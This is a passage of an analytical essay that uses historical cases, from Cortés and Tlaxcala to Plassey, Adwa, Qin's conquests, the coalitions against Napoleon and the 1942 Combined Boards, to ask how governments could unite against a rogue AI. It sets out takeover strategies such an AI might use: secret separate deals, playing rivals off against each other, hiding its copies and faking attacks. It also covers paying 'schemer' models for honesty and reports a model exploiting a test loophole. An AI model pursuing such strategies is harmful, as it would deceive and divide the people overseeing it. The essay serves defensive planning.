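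Tlaxcala did better than most of Spain's other Native allies. Ocon writes that the Spaniards crushed other allies, while some of the defeated Aztecs became prominent nobles under Spanish rule. The Spanish king promised Tlaxcala autonomy in 1535, and it pressed its claim to be a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century. The Tlaxcalans had to keep defending this status. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes a collection of their royal privileges compiled between 1732 and 1808, more than two centuries after the war.

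The decision of 1519 may therefore have been reasonable for Tlaxcala. Tlaxcala escaped an enemy that had been starving it and kept some self-government, although under a much stronger ruler. The region as a whole did far worse. Separate deals are hard to prevent because a group can choose sensibly for itself and still help bring about an outcome that nearly everyone would have rejected.

### Kokotajlo's precedents for an AI takeover

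Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors show that an AI could take over without becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined, which some people assume it would need to do. Besides Cortés, his essay for AI Impacts discusses Francisco Pizarro, who entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor and later ruled through puppets. His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers and seized important ports around the Indian Ocean.

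All three were heavily outnumbered and faced opposition from their own countrymen. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo attributes their success to somewhat better technology and more experience of conquest and diplomacy, which helped them exploit local quarrels. He infers that an AI would not need fantastic new weapons. It could advise one side in a human conflict and might be the real ruler by the end. He admits that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

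In a reply to the essay, Matthew Barnett argued that disease was the main cause of the American conquests, citing estimates that diseases from Europe and Africa killed 90–95% of the Native population. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success. For a while he limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew that limit after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he again said that his overall opinion had not changed.

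The dates support each of them in part. Smallpox cannot explain why Tlaxcala joined Cortés in 1519, because it arrived the following year, and most of Mexico's population loss came in the decades after Tenochtitlan fell. But the epidemic killed leaders in the middle of the war, and the later deaths made Spanish rule much harder to challenge. In Peru an epidemic had struck before Pizarro arrived, and by Barnett's account it killed the Inca emperor and led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

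Navarrete's account also casts doubt on the conquerors' supposed cunning. Everything Cortés learned about local politics came from Native informants, through the translator Malintzin, so he could hardly have understood it better than they did. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler used the Spaniards' divisions to become dominant. Several rulers did use the Spaniards, with some success, until more Spaniards arrived and disease weakened everyone else.

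This weakens Mexico as evidence that a small group can outwit a continent, and suggests that a newcomer needs little cunning when rivals already want its help. Hassig adds that nobody in the war was defending a common Indian interest, because each group had its own.

The political scientist J. C. Sharman also doubts that the conquerors had much of a technological advantage. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over the powers of Asia and Africa before the nineteenth century. He gives more weight to local allies, disease in the Americas, and the Europeans' willingness to defer to strong Asian rulers, many of whom cared much more about land than the sea.

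Albuquerque's record fits this view better than it fits Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan to control the region's trade by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, that same year, and merchants kept using the old Red Sea route. The Portuguese held some valuable ports, while other people still ruled the rest of the region's coast. An AI system with a similarly small advantage might win a foothold and never get much further. An AI adversary, however, would by definition have a large advantage in the skills that decide the contest.

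### How a company took over Bengal

People can also bring in a newcomer to serve their private interests. In the 1750s the English East India Company had a trading settlement at Calcutta in Bengal, one of the richest provinces of the declining Mughal empire. Siraj ud-Daulah, who became nawab (ruler) of Bengal in 1756, captured Calcutta that June. Robert Clive retook it for the Company in January 1757.

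The nawab also had enemies at his own court. The Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who lent to the government and handled much of its revenue, feared for their wealth and position. Mir Jafar, a senior army commander, wanted the throne. They conspired with Clive to replace the nawab. At Plassey on 23 June 1757, Clive's force of about 3,000, mostly Indian soldiers, faced the nawab's army of perhaps 50,000. Mir Jafar and his fellow conspirators commanded much of that army and kept their men out of the battle.

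The Company made Mir Jafar nawab, and he paid it and its employees enormous sums, including £234,000 to Clive. But Mir Jafar could not pay everything he had promised, and in 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. Mir Qasim quarrelled with Company employees over their untaxed private trade and went to war with the Company in 1763. He had the two heads of the Jagat Seth family killed because he suspected them of helping the British. The Company then put Mir Jafar back on the throne.

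Other rulers joined forces against the Company only after it had gained Bengal's money and troops. In October 1764 it defeated the Mughal emperor, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and Mir Qasim at Buxar. Mir Jafar died early in 1765, and that August the emperor granted the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, which gave it control of the taxes that the bankers had once handled.

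The Company's employees in India profited most. The Company itself spent so much on its armies and dividends that the British government had to lend it £1.4 million in 1773. An AI company could face a similar conflict of interest. If a few executives controlled access to a powerful system, a deal with that system might make them rich but ruin the company and the country. A government would need to watch for separate deals by individuals and companies as well as by other states.

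### Why Ethiopia kept its independence

Ethiopia shows that a divided country can unite in time. In the 1880s Menelik, the king of Shewa in Ethiopia, was a rival of the emperor, Yohannes IV. Italy wanted a colony in the region and supplied Menelik with rifles. As in the early stage of the Spanish alliance with Tlaxcala, a newcomer was arming one local power against another.

Yohannes died in battle in March 1889. Menelik claimed the throne and signed a treaty with Italy that May. The Italian text obliged Ethiopia to conduct its foreign relations through Italy, whereas the Amharic text only allowed it to. Italy used its version to claim a protectorate over Ethiopia. Menelik rejected the claim and later renounced the treaty. Meanwhile, he bought modern weapons abroad with help from France and Russia, which were glad to see him frustrate Italy.

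When Italian troops advanced south from their colony of Eritrea in 1895, several of Menelik's old rivals joined him. They included Mengesha, the son of Yohannes, who had earlier negotiated with the Italians, and Tekle Haymanot of Gojjam, whom Menelik had defeated in 1882. Two northern lords who had been fighting for Italy also changed sides shortly before the Battle of Adwa. There, on 1 March 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians defeated an Italian force of roughly 17,000. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October, but it kept Eritrea and invaded again in 1935.

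Several conditions helped Ethiopia's lords unite against Italy. Italy had put its ambitions in writing, so the lords could see what they would lose. Their emperor, Menelik, could reward those who joined him and punish those who did not. He could also buy weapons as good as Italy's from its competitors.

People facing an AI adversary could lack all of these. The system might hide its aims, and no world leader has Menelik's authority over other governments. The nearest equivalent to French rifles would be AI systems from other developers. Unlike rifles, those systems could share the adversary's aims, and arming with them would then make matters worse.

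### How an AI adversary would differ from these newcomers

An AI adversary might need its human allies only briefly. Cortés needed Tlaxcala for about two years, but Spain needed Native labour, taxes and soldiers for centuries, which gave it a reason to keep some of its promises. Once an AI had enough robots to do without people, its allies would have nothing left to bargain with, and they might not foresee when that would happen.

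An AI adversary could also negotiate with many groups at once. Cortés relied heavily on one translator, but an AI could hold thousands of private conversations with ministers, generals and company directors in their own languages, and promise several of them the same prize. Christiano expects such a system to play people with conflicting goals off against each other, and an AI that could negotiate this way would not need unusual powers of persuasion to do so. People could uncover incompatible promises by comparing their offers, but each would have to admit that the AI had approached them.

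Finally, an AI adversary would have no homeland or capital to threaten and no higher authority to hear a complaint. By contrast, the Italian government accepted Ethiopia's independence because it preferred peace to a longer war, and the Tlaxcalans could bypass local officials and appeal to the Spanish king. An agreement with one copy of an AI also might not bind the others.

Modern governments have one advantage over the peoples of Mexico, because they can read about what European empires did to their allies. The peoples of Mexico had never seen this happen, and they had no reason to think of themselves as a single side.

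### The temptation of a separate deal

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country puts its risk of losing its independence to a neighbour at 40%. An AI offers it new defences that would cut this risk to 10%, in return for chips and electricity. With one country's help, the AI would have a 20% chance of taking over later. If both countries helped, their new defences would cancel out and the AI's chance of taking over would rise to 40%. If only the neighbour accepted, the country's risk from the neighbour would rise to 70%. The table combines the two dangers, treating them as independent, to give the country's total risk of losing its independence.

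| | Neighbour refuses the AI's offer | Neighbour accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Country refuses | 40% | 76% |
| Country accepts | 28% | 64% |

Each country is safer if it accepts the AI's offer, whatever its neighbour does. But if both accept, each is in more danger than if both had refused. The AI can therefore get both to accept without lying to either.

Governments could make separate deals with the AI less attractive by promising not to exploit one another's emergencies, for example by agreeing to freeze troop movements while they dealt with a rogue AI. If such promises led the country to put the original risk from its neighbour at only 5%, it would have no reason to be the first to accept the AI's help, which would itself bring a 20% risk. These promises have to come early. Some later accounts say the Aztecs offered to share their empire with Tlaxcala, but by then the two had been at war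 for decades.

Governments could also agree to report any offer they received from an AI and to protect any country that refused one. These measures would work best where officials feared neighbouring states, and less well against what Schweller calls jackals, states that want a share of the gains whether or not anyone threatens them.

Some researchers want people to bargain with AI systems openly and much earlier, while developers can still shut them down. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and make enforceable contracts. They argue that a system with no rights has little to lose by attacking people, and that the chance to profit from trade would give it a reason to keep the peace.

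Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris make a narrower proposal in *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). They use "schemers" to mean AI systems that secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend. A schemer that doubted it could take over might accept payment to reveal its aims or help with safety research. A developer could hold the money in trust, to be spent on a harmless purpose the schemer chose.

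Trust is the main difficulty for both sides. Developers control nearly everything a model sees and often test it with invented situations, so it has little reason to believe an offer. A developer could make its offers more credible by reserving a phrase that it never uses falsely and by having an outside body hold the money. The developer would also have to check that the model had kept its side of the deal, which is hard if the model does work that people cannot judge.

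These bargains differ from a separate deal because the developer makes them before a crisis, in public, with a system it still controls. They are worth trying on weak systems, since a confession would be useful and the payments could be small. The bargains probably would not restrain an AI adversary that was confident of winning. Paying a system to stop making threats could teach later systems to make threats, so it would be safer to pay only for honesty and useful work.

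### Accusations of opportunism in 2026

Governments and companies were accusing one another of opportunism before any AI adversary existed. Catherine Thorbecke's Korea Times column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* reports that Beijing dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow development as an attempt to hold China back.

On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The dispute was about taking technology rather than exaggerating danger, but it made the two governments less inclined to believe each other's warnings.

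Similar suspicions had divided Americans the year before. In June 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and Amodei denied ever saying so. That October David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it, and Anthropic rejected the charge.

A company can benefit from a warning and still believe it. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". His plan would hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but it would also open Anthropic to outside evaluators. The Korea Times notes that Anthropic warned investors of existential dangers in the prospectus for its share sale. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than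 it looks.

China's position is mixed too. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" that worried Americans, though he accepted the need for balance. This argument would suit a company trying to catch up, but it could also accurately describe weaker models. Some in China already share the American concern. In its September safety framework, the Chinese government warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raised the question of whether AI could exceed human control. DeepSeek's founder co-wrote a paper that called the behaviour of AI agents untrustworthy. According to the US company Frontier Security, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model exploited a loophole in its test environment.

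None of these statements proves that anyone invented a danger for advantage. Other governments can judge a proposal without settling the question of motive by asking whether it would limit the country or company making it, and whether outsiders can check the evidence. Embedded evaluators pass the first test. Export controls aimed at a rival fail it, even if they are good policy for other reasons. The second test would matter more in an emergency. If Washington asked Beijing to shut down data centres because an American model had escaped, Chinese officials would have to consider whether the request was another attempt to slow them down. They would be more likely to act if they could find traces of the system on their own networks, and if American data centres were shutting down at the same time.

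## Whether rivals combine against a common danger

A government could believe an AI adversary was real, refuse every deal with it, and still contribute nothing to the defence because it expected other countries to pay. The temptation to free-ride depends partly on how much each government knows about the effort required.

### Ten states and one defence

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten states face an AI adversary and that each will lose 100 if their common defence fails. A state that joins the defence gives up 10. A state that stays out keeps this 10 and gains 5 by exploiting the others while they are busy, for example by taking their export markets. It is therefore 15 better off than if it had joined, unless its absence causes the defence to fail.

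If everyone knows that the defence needs exactly eight states, and eight have joined, none of them should leave, because a state that left would gain 15 and lose 100. The other two can safely stay out. Doing nothing is also stable for all ten, since a state that joined alone would pay 10, give up 5 and still lose 100. The states have to agree on which eight will act, and after that each of the eight has a selfish reason to keep its word.

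Now suppose that nobody knows how many states the defence needs, and that every number from one to ten is equally likely. Each new member raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, which saves that member 10 on average, but it still gives up 15 by joining instead of staying out. Every state therefore does better by staying out, whatever the others do. The defence fails and each of the ten loses 100, when each would have lost only 10 if all had joined.

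The states can escape this trap without perfect information. If they knew that the defence needed between five and ten states, and all ten had joined, one state's leaving would cause a failure in only one of the six possible cases. The state that left would lose nearly 17 on average, which is more than the 15 it would gain, so it should stay. If the number needed could also be four, the average loss would fall to about 14, and the state would do better to leave.

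### Experiments with students and real money

Researchers have tested this reasoning in games about climate change, which also requires countries to share the cost of avoiding a disaster. In a 2008 experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, groups of six had to put €120 into a common fund over ten rounds. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 a round. If the group missed its target, the players risked losing all the money they had kept. The risk was 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

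A fair share was €20. At a 90% risk, a player who paid it in a successful group kept €20, while one who paid nothing in a failed group could expect to keep only €4. Even so, only about half of the groups at that risk reached the target. At a 10% risk, paying nothing made sense, because a player could expect to keep €36 even if the group failed. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed the target by a small margin, so their members paid most of the money needed without getting any protection.

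Those players knew how much they had to raise, but Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to each group member. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and announced how much they would contribute, but these promises weren't binding.

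When the group knew it needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When the target was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. In another twenty groups, the target was set between 100 and 200 by spinning a wheel after the students had contributed. All twenty failed, contributing about 80 chips on average. When the target was known, 98% of students contributed at least as much as they had promised, compared with at most a quarter when it was unknown.

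If governments behave as the students did, disagreement about how bad an AI takeover would be matters less than disagreement about what would prevent it. A minister who fears extinction and one who fears a permanent loss of power could support the same plan if both knew what it had to include. However, every student accepted that the loss was real, whereas some governments may doubt that an AI adversary is possible.

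Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much uncertainty groups could tolerate. An expensive chip cost its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. If the target could lie anywhere in a range of 20 chips, each chip within that range reduced the buyer's expected loss by only 75 cents (€15 divided by 20), so it was not worth buying. In a range of 10, each chip saved the buyer €1.50. In theory, a chip was worth buying only if the range was narrower than about 16 chips.

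Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, added a warning to a game much like Milinski's. The 240 players in Australia each had $40 and played in groups of six. Some groups knew at first only that the target was between $0 and $240, and the warning in the sixth of ten rounds gave them a narrower range.

| Experiment | What players knew about the target | Groups that succeeded, out of ten |
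|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg | Exactly 150 chips | 8 |
| | 145 to 155 | 4 |
| | 140 to 160 | 0 |
| | 135 to 165 | 0 |
| | 100 to 200 | 0 |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | Exactly $120 | 9 |
| | $0 to $240 | 3 |
| | $84 to $156, learned halfway | 4 |
| | $108 to $132, learned halfway | 7 |

In the table, success in the chip games means buying enough to be completely safe. In the Australian game it means raising $120, the average target, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

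The precise warning increased payments in the second half of the game. It also appeared to raise the number of successful groups from three to seven, but with only ten groups of each kind, that difference could be due to chance. Only two of the groups that received the precise warning raised the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although that was just $22 per player. Governments that received a fairly good estimate of an AI's strength might likewise prepare for the middle of the range and hope the AI was no stronger than that.

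Other changes to the game can help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which the rules first made poor players pay the maximum and rich players pay nothing. When players could then make pledges, the rich promised to make up the difference, the poor believed them, and far more groups succeeded. In another game, an interim target at the halfway point helped a little. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, though it had no effect on committed free-riders.

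Unlike the students, who were playing for a few euros, governments can negotiate for years and punish one another, which could make cooperation easier. But governments may also find it harder, because the students had no history of war and nobody was trying to turn them against each other.

### Why six states failed to stop Qin

Political scientists have long debated how reliably states balance against a strong power. Much of their evidence came from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looked at other periods and regions and found no general tendency towards balance. A companion book, *Balance of Power in World History* (2007), presents eight case studies of balancing and its failure. Free-riding hindered balancing, as did rulers' difficulty in reforming their own states. Rulers were also often unsure which power was the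 greatest threat until it was very strong.

The findings are consistent with states responding to a growing power but failing to stop it. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, the political scientist Daniel Nexon summarised his review of four books and concluded that the evidence contradicted the strong versions of balance-of-power theory but that a weaker version might hold.

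China in the fourth and third centuries BC is a clear example of rivals failing to combine against a common danger. Qin was one of seven large states, and by 221 BC it had conquered the other six, which together had been larger than Qin. In *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007), Victoria Hui explains how Qin strengthened itself through reforms at home and kept its rivals divided.

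The six sometimes cooperated. Three of them, Qi, Han and Wei, defeated Qin in 296 BC and made it return land. But in 284 BC several states joined Qin in attacking Qi, which then looked like the greater danger, and Qi never fully recovered. In 260 BC Qin trapped the main army of Zhao, another of the six. An adviser told Qi's king that Zhao protected Qi as lips protect teeth, but the king refused Zhao's request for grain, and Zhao's army starved and surrendered.

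Wei and Chu helped save Zhao's capital in 257 BC, and five states defeated Qin together ten years later. Qin went back to bribing ministers and making separate agreements. It began its final conquests in 230 BC and took its rivals one at a time. Qi, the farthest from Qin, stayed neutral while the other five fell, then surrendered with little fighting. Ancient accounts say that Qin had bribed Qi's chief minister.

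Qin's rivals could see its armies for more than a century and still failed to unite for long. An AI adversary might give people less time to respond and fewer visible signs of danger. In 284 BC, Qin succeeded in having its rivals attack the wrong state. An AI adversary could do the same by making one country's network attacks look worse than the AI's own. However, Qin could govern the land it conquered and use the people there as soldiers, an advantage an AI adversary might lack.

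### The coalitions against Napoleon

European states fought France in seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815, and the first five failed, partly because members left. In July 1793 Britain and Prussia promised that neither would make peace alone. Prussia broke that promise in April 1795, when it was short of money and wanted its troops for the partition of Poland. In 1805 Prussia stayed neutral while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia, and it accepted Hanover from him as a reward. The next year it fought him and lost most of its army within weeks, before Russian help could arrive.

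Napoleon's disastrous invasion of Russia in 1812 gave his enemies a better chance of defeating him. Prussia and Austria joined Britain and Russia against him in 1813, but the allies' aims still differed. Austria wanted to leave France strong enough to offset Russia, and its foreign minister, Metternich, was willing to let Napoleon keep his throne. Napoleon repeatedly refused the terms he was offered or delayed. He had also attacked states that were willing to cooperate with him, which made a separate peace look unsafe.

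In March 1814, a month before Napoleon abdicated, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed the Treaty of Chaumont, a twenty-year alliance against France. Each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace. Britain would also pay the other three £5 million that year, divided equally. Because the allied armies were marching together, a shortage of troops would have been hard to hide. Any of the three that left the alliance would lose its share of the subsidy, about £1.7 million.

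The allies soon quarrelled over Poland and Saxony. In January 1815 Britain and Austria made a secret alliance with defeated France against Prussia and Russia. Napoleon escaped from exile and reached Paris on 20 March, and five days later Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia renewed the promises they had made at Chaumont. Napoleon found a copy of the secret treaty in Paris and sent it to the Russian tsar, hoping to split his enemies. The tsar stayed in the coalition, and the allies defeated Napoleon at Waterloo in June.

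An AI adversary could try the same trick with genuine documents it had stolen. The tsar had good reason to be angry, but he already knew who Napoleon was and what he had done. A government that learned of an ally's secret dealings before it had identified the AI might draw a different conclusion. Governments might also get only one chance to combine against an AI, whereas Europe needed six coalitions and 22 years to force Napoleon's first abdication.

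### What bans on a separate peace did

On 1 and 2 January 1942, 26 governments signed the Declaration by United Nations. Each promised to use its full resources against the Axis countries it was fighting, to cooperate with the other signatories, and not to make a separate armistice or peace. The careful wording let Stalin sign without going to war with Japan, and the Soviet Union stayed neutral towards Japan until August 1945. The United States and Britain still got his promise to fight Germany and not make a separate peace.

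Governments have made this promise many times, with mixed results.

| Promise not to make a separate peace | What happened |
|---|---|
| Britain and Prussia, July 1793 | Prussia made peace in April 1795 |
| Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia, March 1814 | All four stayed until Napoleon abdicated |
| Britain, France and Russia, September 1914 | A new Russian government made peace in March 1918 |
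| Britain and France, March 1940 | France signed an armistice in June 1940 |
| 26 governments, January 1942 | None of the main allies made a separate peace |

Prussia broke its promise not to make a separate peace when it ran out of money, revolutionary Russia did so when new rulers took over, and France did so when its army collapsed. Allies kept the promise in 1814 and after 1942, when together they had more men and money than the enemy and had reason to expect victory. These cases don't show that the promise itself kept the alliances together. It probably helped by giving each government some assurance that it would not have to fight alone, and a reason to refuse offers it might otherwise have considered.

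Other arrangements supported the wartime promise. The United States sent its allies weapons and food, and joint boards allocated supplies. Stalin also had little reason to trust a new pact with Hitler, who had broken their 1939 pact. But the allies remained suspicious of one another. In March 1945, when American officers met a German general in Switzerland to discuss the surrender of German forces in Italy, Stalin accused his allies of bargaining behind his back. Roosevelt denied it. Moscow had known about the contacts, but Soviet officers had not been allowed to attend.

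Countries facing an AI adversary would need to agree beforehand on who may communicate with it and who must be present. They could not judge a suspected betrayal by watching troop movements, as Stalin could, because the AI could hold talks in private and fabricate others. A larger difference is that the AI might be much stronger than its opponents. Some of them might then make separate terms with it, as France did with Germany in June 1940, three months after promising Britain that it would not.

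### Reagan's aliens on Halley's Comet

The alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union ended soon after they defeated their common enemy. Forty years after the war, on 19 November 1985, President Ronald Reagan gave a toast at a dinner in Geneva with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Reagan said that if people discovered that aliens were approaching on Halley's Comet to attack the Earth, the knowledge would unite all the peoples of the world.

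Reagan had also raised the idea privately. In 2009, Gorbachev recalled that Reagan had asked him during a walk whether they could set aside their differences if the world faced an invasion, and that he had agreed (Smithsonian magazine, *Reagan and Gorbachev Agreed to Pause the Cold War*). In December 1985, Reagan repeated the idea to students in Maryland, adding that people would forget their "little local differences", according to the Concord Monitor (2017).

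Neither leader had to give anything up to agree to this, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they would have done. The example also makes cooperation unusually easy. Everyone could see the comet, astronomers knew when it would arrive, and the aliens had no allies on Earth. An AI adversary would probably start on computers that people owned and wanted to keep using, and there would be no obvious date of attack. Some governments might regard it as an ally, as Tlaxcala regarded the Spaniards.

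### Races and agreements in Intelligence Rising

Reagan's example leaves out the danger that rivals create while competing, which is the subject of the strategy game Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represented the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and research projects, some in secret, as they moved towards AI that could transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deployed such a system without enough safety work, a dice roll could result in global catastrophe.

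Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into inspections. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Agreements rushed through near the end of a game often collapsed, leading to cyberattacks or war.

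In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the leading team a chance to delay deployment because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it. Many players knew the subject well, and in at least ten games most of them worked in AI development or governance. Companies also spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. It is therefore hard to attribute the teams' failure to wait to ignorance, though players may take risks in a game that they would not take in real life.

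In the games, teams that were behind sometimes attacked the leader shortly before it could deploy its system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think these teams did so partly because they expected the winner to impose its values on everyone. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires an earlier agreement protecting the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states. This would reduce the fear of losing, but the loser would need some way to enforce the agreement once the winner had an overwhelming advantage. Prospects were best when teams recognized the danger early, spent years building trust, and used rigorous inspections. Pausing before reaching the most advanced AI also often prevented disaster.

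The evidence has clear biases. The three facilitators who supplied it designed the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. The rules encouraged a race and made AI progress faster than the designers expected at the time. Many players came from circles already worried about AI, and most of those playing China were probably not Chinese. The games are useful for finding ways an agreement could fail, but their success rate cannot be used to estimate how often real governments would cooperate.

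They also tested prevention rather than defence against a system that had escaped. After an escape, governments might cooperate more readily, since no country could hope to win the race alone, or they might keep competing because each believed its own AI was still under control.

### Which conditions an AI could remove by hiding

Rivals have combined more successfully when several conditions were present, though none guaranteed success.

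| Condition | Where it helped | Whether hiding would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Members agree on who the enemy is | Against Napoleon in 1815 and the Axis after 1941 | Yes, if the AI can make its attacks look like a state's |
| Members know how much effort is enough | Experiments with a known target | Yes, if the AI conceals how many copies exist and where |
| A separate deal looks worthless | After Napoleon and Hitler betrayed their partners | Partly, because the AI could keep its bargains secret |
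| Members can check each other's efforts | Armies marching together in 1814 | Partly, because the AI could falsify records but not remove the chips |
| A rich member helps the others pay | British money in 1814, American supplies in the Second World War | No |

The first two conditions are the most vulnerable. A hidden AI would leave governments unsure whom they were fighting and how much effort would be enough to stop it. The experiments suggest that the second uncertainty alone can ruin an alliance, even when all its members want to avoid disaster. If each country could persuade itself that its own contribution probably made no difference, the AI would not need to turn them against each other.

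Governments could partly avoid this by agreeing on a task they can measure. They can count how many large data centres have registered their chips and shown that they can shut down within an hour, even if they don't know how many copies of an AI they have to find. Completing the task might not defeat the AI, but it would give each government a definite share of the work. The Treaty of Chaumont similarly required 150,000 men from each ally, though the allies did not know whether that would be enough.

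A definite task would not stop free-riding by itself, so Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries outside it. In the ten-state illustration where the number of states needed is completely unknown, joining costs a state 15 and saves it 10. If the other members imposed a penalty of 6 on any state that left, leaving would save that state 15 but cost it 16, the lost 10 plus the penalty. All ten would then have a reason to stay, even without knowing how many states the defence needed.

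Cutting off access to AI chips could serve as such a penalty, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It would work best against countries that import their chips. It would be harder to use against the United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most, because much of the chip industry depends on American technology and China is building its own supply.

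## Pooling resources, and who would control the pool

In 1814 Britain paid its allies to keep their armies in the field, but each ally still commanded its own troops. Countries facing an AI adversary could likewise share resources while each kept control of what it contributed. Alternatively, they could hand the resources to a joint body that decided how to use them, even if some contributors disagreed.

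Whether governments lend their chips or hand them over would matter most in a dispute. A government that has only lent its chips can take them back. Handing them over lets its partners plan on having them, but the government may then see them used for something it opposes.

### What countries could pool

| Resource | Sharing under separate control | Joint control |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A country lends another country's defenders time on its chips | One body assigns work to every member's data centres |
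| Safety researchers | Teams exchange staff and results | One laboratory employs them and sets their tasks |
| Incident data | Each government sends the reports it chooses to release | One office can demand records from any member's companies |
| Defensive tools | Members give each other software repairs and detection programs | One body builds the tools and decides who gets them first |
| Money | Each country pays for its own part of a plan | Members pay fixed shares into one budget |

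Incident data would be the easiest to pool, because a government can share a report and still keep it. Suppose 20 countries each receive five incident reports a year, and one report in 20 describes the same unusual trick. A country that reads only its own reports has about a 2% chance of seeing the trick at least twice in a year. An office that reads all 100 would see it about five times. Defensive tools are also easy to copy, though an adversary that obtained one could learn how to avoid it.

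Chips and researchers can do only one job at a time, so a country that contributes them can't use them for its own work. Joint control is most useful when a task is too big for any one member. Training a large model requires fast connections between chips, so ten countries that each had a tenth of the necessary chips would probably have to gather them in one place. The country that hosted the site could then seize it.

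### The Combined Boards of 1942

The United States and Britain began pooling war supplies within two months of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The US State Department's *Joint Memorandum*, whose text dates from January 1942, treats all the munitions of both countries as "in a common pool". Roosevelt and Churchill set up joint boards for munitions, shipping and raw materials that month, and for food and production in June.

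Churchill wanted two munitions boards, one in London under him and one in Washington under Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, objected that handing out weapons was too important to strategy to leave to civilians. He got his way, and Hopkins's board answered to the Combined Chiefs of Staff, a committee of the top American and British commanders. The raw materials board had two members, one American and one British, so neither country could outvote the other (*Combined Raw Materials Board*, 1943).

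Other allies had less influence. In the US State Department's *United States Minutes*, Roosevelt worries that the smaller of the 26 allied nations will feel left out. Canada asked for a seat on the munitions board and didn't get one, though it joined the food and production boards in November 1942.

The shipping board failed, although the same two leaders had created it in the same month as the munitions board. The US Army and Navy controlled most American shipping and refused to share responsibility for it. By spring 1943 the board was practically inactive. The munitions board did better, probably because the commanders who controlled the weapons also supervised the pool. A compute pool would need the support of the companies that run the data centres.

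The boards lasted through the war. In January 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders agreed to keep the food, raw materials and production boards until Japan's defeat, according to the US State Department's *Work of the Combined Food Board, the Combined Raw Materials Board*. The raw materials and production boards closed that December, and the food board closed in 1946.

### Atomic cooperation and its collapse

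Atomic research was harder to pool than shells or rubber, because the knowledge would still be valuable after the war. In October 1941 Roosevelt suggested a joint project, but Britain, whose scientists were then ahead, hesitated. By January 1943 the Americans had overtaken the British and were sharing much less information with them.

Churchill recovered some access through the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on its secrets. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian supervised the partnership. In July 1945 Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan.

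Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 to continue the partnership after the war. But Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not find his copy of the agreement. Congress, which knew nothing of the promises made at Quebec, passed a law in August 1946 that stopped the sharing of atomic secrets. Britain had a veto on paper but no physical control of the American factories, so it could do little to prevent this. In January 1947 it decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

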